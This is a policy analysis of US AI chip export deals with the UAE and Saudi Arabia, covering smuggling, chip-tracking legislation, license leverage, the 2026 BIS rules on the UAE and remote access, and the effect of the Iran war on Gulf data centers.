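David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought people worried too much about chip diversion. In *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, Alper (2025) quoted him describing "server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons". "They don’t walk out doors," he said, and it was "very easy" to verify that they were in the right place. A month later, according to The National (2025), he told an audience that chips were not like "diamonds in a briefcase" and that he knew the Gulf states would honor their security agreement.

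Sacks's point about counting is reasonable for a site like Stargate UAE. Nvidia's large racks hold 72 chips each, so G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 1,400 racks. A small team could count those, and it would be hard to remove many from a well-known campus unnoticed.

But smugglers can also divert chips, or whole racks, before they reach the data center. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, and each sale is a chance to divert them. In November 2026, Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg investigation that found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a huge Shanghai data center. According to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026), Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s, the model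 that Humain ordered, to the hardware company Gigabyte Technology.

The smuggling trade appears to be large. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nearly as many as the whole UAE would get in a year under the reported deal. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Individual cases are easier to assess. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

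None of these cases took place in the Gulf. Grunewald describes a common pattern in which a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear use for. G42, by contrast, is well known and plans to put its chips on a campus that satellites can photograph. Sacks was wrong about the chip trade in general, but he may be right that Abu Dhabi is a poor place to smuggle from. His argument does not address remote access or misuse by the Emirati government, which are the more serious dangers at such a site because neither requires moving a chip.

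The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that it was one of three measures on their way into the annual defense bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act had not become law by early December.

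The chip industry has objected that tracking is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill may require less than its supporters hope. It would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, company statements and pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the March text, points out that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection could borrow racks to show the inspector.

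### Making the threat of refusal work

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought officials' strongest penalty for a violation was to refuse future export licenses, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years.

A buyer that adds 100,000 chips a year and replaces each one after four years eventually has 400,000. A threat by Washington to stop issuing licenses would be serious, because the buyer would lose a quarter of its chips in the first year and half by the end of the second.

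A buyer that received all 400,000 chips in a single year would lose none of them for about four years, and might keep them running longer if it could not get new ones. It would still fall behind in building the best models. At Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of seven months, a stockpile that matched the leader's on the day of the cutoff would have less than a third of the leader's computing power a year later. But surveillance and nuclear weapons modeling do not require the world's largest cluster, so the threat of refusing more chips protects the American lead better than it prevents misuse.

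Smaller, regular shipments would help, because the buyer would always have future shipments to lose. Newsroom America reported that Foster had told MIT Technology Review about a more drastic plan, a bill requiring a license to operate advanced chips. A chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. In principle, this would let Washington act against chips it had already allowed a buyer to import. Gulf governments would have good reason to resist it. They could retaliate by freezing payments, turning back to Chinese suppliers or trying to seize the chips, all of which Just Security listed as possible responses if the deals went wrong.

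A cutoff also has to cover every seller. Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after that company resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed went on to import $787 million worth of Nvidia chips. A government's license requirement also binds resellers, so a government can do better than a single company if it has the staff to enforce the requirement. BIS suffered layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank that has suggested adopting the Carnegie conditions.

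The harder problem is that the US government may not want to refuse chip exports. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* noted that Sacks promised American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power in the UAE. Cutting off the whole country would therefore hurt those companies too. The American Security Project also suggested that business deals between Gulf leaders and Trump family companies might be affecting judgments about national security.

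US officials can refuse chips most easily when they only have to wait, as was the case after Trump's visit in May 2025. Just Security reported that the chips did not flow at first. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to receive advanced chips without a license, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Washington would now have to restore the license requirement before it could punish G42.

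## What the United States obtained and how the terms changed

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that the chips were worth more than the Gulf seemed to be offering. Above all, they wanted the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries. Gulf sovereign wealth funds could put billions of dollars into Chinese companies and help them catch up. A Gulf fund that could buy American chips while backing Chinese chipmakers would also have an unfair advantage over American investors, who already face limits on financing those industries.

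They also wanted both governments to write their own export control laws, keep American technology separate from Chinese technology, and limit investment by Chinese funds that might siphon off technology. Military ties were a lower priority. Washington could ask for an end to joint exercises with China and for proof that Beijing had given up any suspected military facilities in the UAE. Other possible requests included limits on Huawei's 5G equipment, friendlier votes at the United Nations, lower tariffs and better access for US forces. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conceded that tying so many issues together has drawbacks. One is presumably that a government under pressure can offer a UN vote instead of giving up its Chinese investments.

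The Gulf states might not have agreed to much of this. Leber (2025) argued in *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* that no amount of American investment or technology sharing would turn them away from China, at least for now. But a ban on investing in two Chinese industries would be a much smaller concession than a change of alignment, and US officials could check at least the holdings that funds disclose.

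Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not want Washington to accept investment pledges in return for chips. The totals often include projects already under way, and optimistic projections tend to shrink. If a Gulf fund pledges $10 billion but had planned to spend $7 billion of it anyway, the deal brings in at most $3 billion. Phillips-Robins also pointed out in Just Security in 2025 that much of the promised money comes from selling oil to China, even though the deal is meant to loosen ties with Beijing.

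The UAE's promise to match its own data centers with ones in the United States is firmer than a promise to invest a set amount, because outsiders can see whether the data centers exist. Phillips-Robins had suggested a similar arrangement, in which later batches of chips would depend on equal progress in building in the United States, but this works only while Washington still has batches to withhold.

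### Could Washington have driven a harder bargain?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy believed that the United States had more leverage in May 2025 than it would have for years, largely because China could not supply chips at scale. Phillips-Robins used estimates that SMIC's output of Huawei AI chips would double from about 200,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025. Even at the highest estimate for 2025, about 800,000, filling the UAE's quota would have left Huawei with only 300,000 chips for all of China.

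China relied heavily on smuggled and rented chips in 2026, so it is unlikely to export its own chips in bulk, although that reliance is not a measure of Huawei's output. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warned that the chance to form Gulf partnerships could pass as Chinese chips improve. That may still happen, but it was not a reason to settle quickly in 2025.

The administration did use its leverage. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, the kind of concession that Phillips-Robins trusted least.

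### The November 2025 licenses

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* leaves it unclear whether 35,000 GB300 chips was the limit for G42 and Humain combined or for each company. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 for each, and Just Security wrote that the approvals were enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The total was therefore up to 70,000.

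G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. In a January 2026 memo, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the sale modest because a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. He thought the precedent mattered more, since the two governments now had a legal route to much larger exports.

The licenses required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS promised to monitor them. In quantity and form, the licenses were close to what Phillips-Robins had recommended. But the department's announcement did not specify the requirements, and two months later Soliman was still urging it to publish them so that companies would know the rules before they invested. Publishing them would also have let outsiders judge whether they were adequate.

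Few details are available about deliveries. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. Before July 2026, G42 had received only what Just Security called a "first batch", of unspecified size.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other close allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also took the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions over missile technology and chemical and biological weapons.

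That change alone would have let exporters ship AI chips anywhere in the UAE without a license, because BIS was enforcing the license requirement only for certain restricted groups, and the UAE was no longer in one of them. BIS therefore kept a special requirement for the UAE, under which an exporter still needs a license unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

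| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No expiry date; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | No | Exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
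| MGX, an Emirati AI investment fund | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved entity can buy. It includes neither the 500,000 chips a year reported in 2025 nor the four-fifths share for American companies. Both may still apply under unpublished terms, since BIS described the exemptions as consistent with the May 2025 agreement.

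BIS also created a faster way to approve companies. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide on a request. The rule gives no role to the departments of Defense and Energy, which normally have a vote, although some Pentagon officials had doubted G42's break with China.

The main condition left on G42 is that it and Core42 become US companies by the April deadline. If they don't, BIS says they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Majority American ownership could give Washington real influence over the company, but a new American parent with the same owners and chairman would change little.

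### What Washington got in return

Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Leber argued in Just Security later that month that the administration had given up oversight of the technology, made it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips remotely, and obtained little visible in return.

The three writers were mostly right about oversight. Officials had imposed the security conditions through licenses, so new shipments to exempt buyers are no longer subject to them. But they overstated the change when they wrote that the administration had lifted restrictions on the UAE's ability to buy AI chips, since Emirati companies without an exemption still need licenses.

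Some protections also apply to the exempt buyers. G42 still needs permission to send chips on to China or transfer them to an unapproved company in the UAE. BIS stated that approval does not override the controls on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. These protections preserve much of Phillips-Robins's condition on re-exports, but not the conditions on cybersecurity and regular reporting. According to Morgan Lewis, some Emirati companies have already built compliance programs to satisfy earlier licenses. The companies may well keep these programs, but Washington has less power to require them to.

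The claim about remote access was correct at the time. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. US export rules therefore did not stop an Emirati data center from renting chips to a Chinese company unless a license condition prohibited it.

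The government's own account of what the United States received gives the critics considerable support. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its renewed promise to make matching investments in American data centers. According to the Federal Register notice, the UAE also had more than $1 trillion invested in the United States and had become a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade.

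None of this restricts Emirati investment in Chinese AI or chips. The investment promise dates from 2025, and BIS did not present the security commitment as new. Phillips-Robins had asked for better export controls, among other things, so progress on them should count. But Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in its new country group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate restrictions on weapons-related technology.

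The administration's best defense is that the UAE provided military support in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had listed better military access as something the United States might get in exchange for chips, and help in a war is worth more than a vague pledge to invest. Phillips-Robins's account of leverage in 2025 focused on what the Gulf needed from Washington. By mid-2026 Washington needed more from Abu Dhabi, even though China's chip shortage had not ended. But rewarding an ally for past help gives it little reason to change its dealings with China.

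Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Just Security put the price at half a billion dollars and noted that the purchase came before the November 2025 licenses. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced either decision, but it makes a bargain with partly secret terms harder for the public to trust.

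### Whether the November rule closes the gap

Four months after lifting restrictions on the UAE's approved buyers, BIS restricted what they can rent to Chinese companies. Its 19 November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies to data centers "wherever located". The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is 0.3 percent of what G42 would have received each year under the terms reported in 2025.

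The new restriction probably applies to G42, Core42 and the eight American companies. BIS put it in part 744 of the regulations. Under the July rule, approved status does not override that part. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no exception for the UAE.

The owner or operator of a data center must obtain a license if the data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, even if its chips were imported for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Splitting the work between sites may not avoid the requirement because, according to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centers. Operators must also investigate who owns and controls their customers.

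This rule restores most of the protection against Chinese remote access that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors said Washington had lost, and it adds some protection for chips that previously had no license conditions. BIS will judge license applications case by case and may still approve them. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Customers who hide their Chinese ownership remain a problem, as they were under licensing.

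The November rule leaves other gaps. It does not restore the cybersecurity conditions or regular reports on chip locations, and it does not address surveillance by the Emirati government, which can itself import chips without a license. BIS also used the rule to formally remove the AI diffusion rule's controls on model weights. It had never enforced those controls, but a future administration that wanted them would now have to write new ones.

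Washington gained a new threat against host governments. BIS warned that it could downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, or impose new license requirements on them. The UAE now has favored status and could lose it. But BIS would then be penalizing an important military partner, which is a bigger political step than refusing one company's next license.

### War and the cost of building in the Gulf

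The Iran war showed that the data centers might be bombed, a danger that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's 2025 test did not cover. Leber had warned in November 2025 about placing critical infrastructure on a "geopolitical fault line".

Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that missiles had just hit the company's Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video. Satellite images suggested construction there was continuing.

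Two of the three writers had published a cost model in which they estimated that a 100-megawatt data center took an average of 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They assumed the war would add a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of capital spending each year. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

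The delay alone would turn a two-month lead into a four-month lag, and the insurance would add $25 million a year to a $5 billion project. Permission to import chips does not help much if companies choose to install them elsewhere. These figures are based on assumptions about a war still in progress, so a lasting peace could restore some of the advantage.

### Saudi Arabia and the April 2027 deadline

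Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia remains outside the favored country group, as does Israel, and Humain still needs licenses. Washington can therefore still attach conditions to Saudi shipments and ask for concessions on China. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors expected Saudi Arabia and other countries in the region to demand the same terms as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis thought the UAE rule would be the template for future deals. Saudi officials had meanwhile begun to emphasize practical uses of AI over training new models, which may make them less impatient for chips.

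The remote-access rule is the main change since the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. BIS did not mention any change to the list of approved UAE buyers in its summary of the rule. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Leber had predicted that political scrutiny would grow if control of Congress changed. The new majority takes over in January, three months before G42's exemption expires, and can hold hearings on what the UAE has given in return. But BIS will decide whether to extend the exemption and what counts as a US company.
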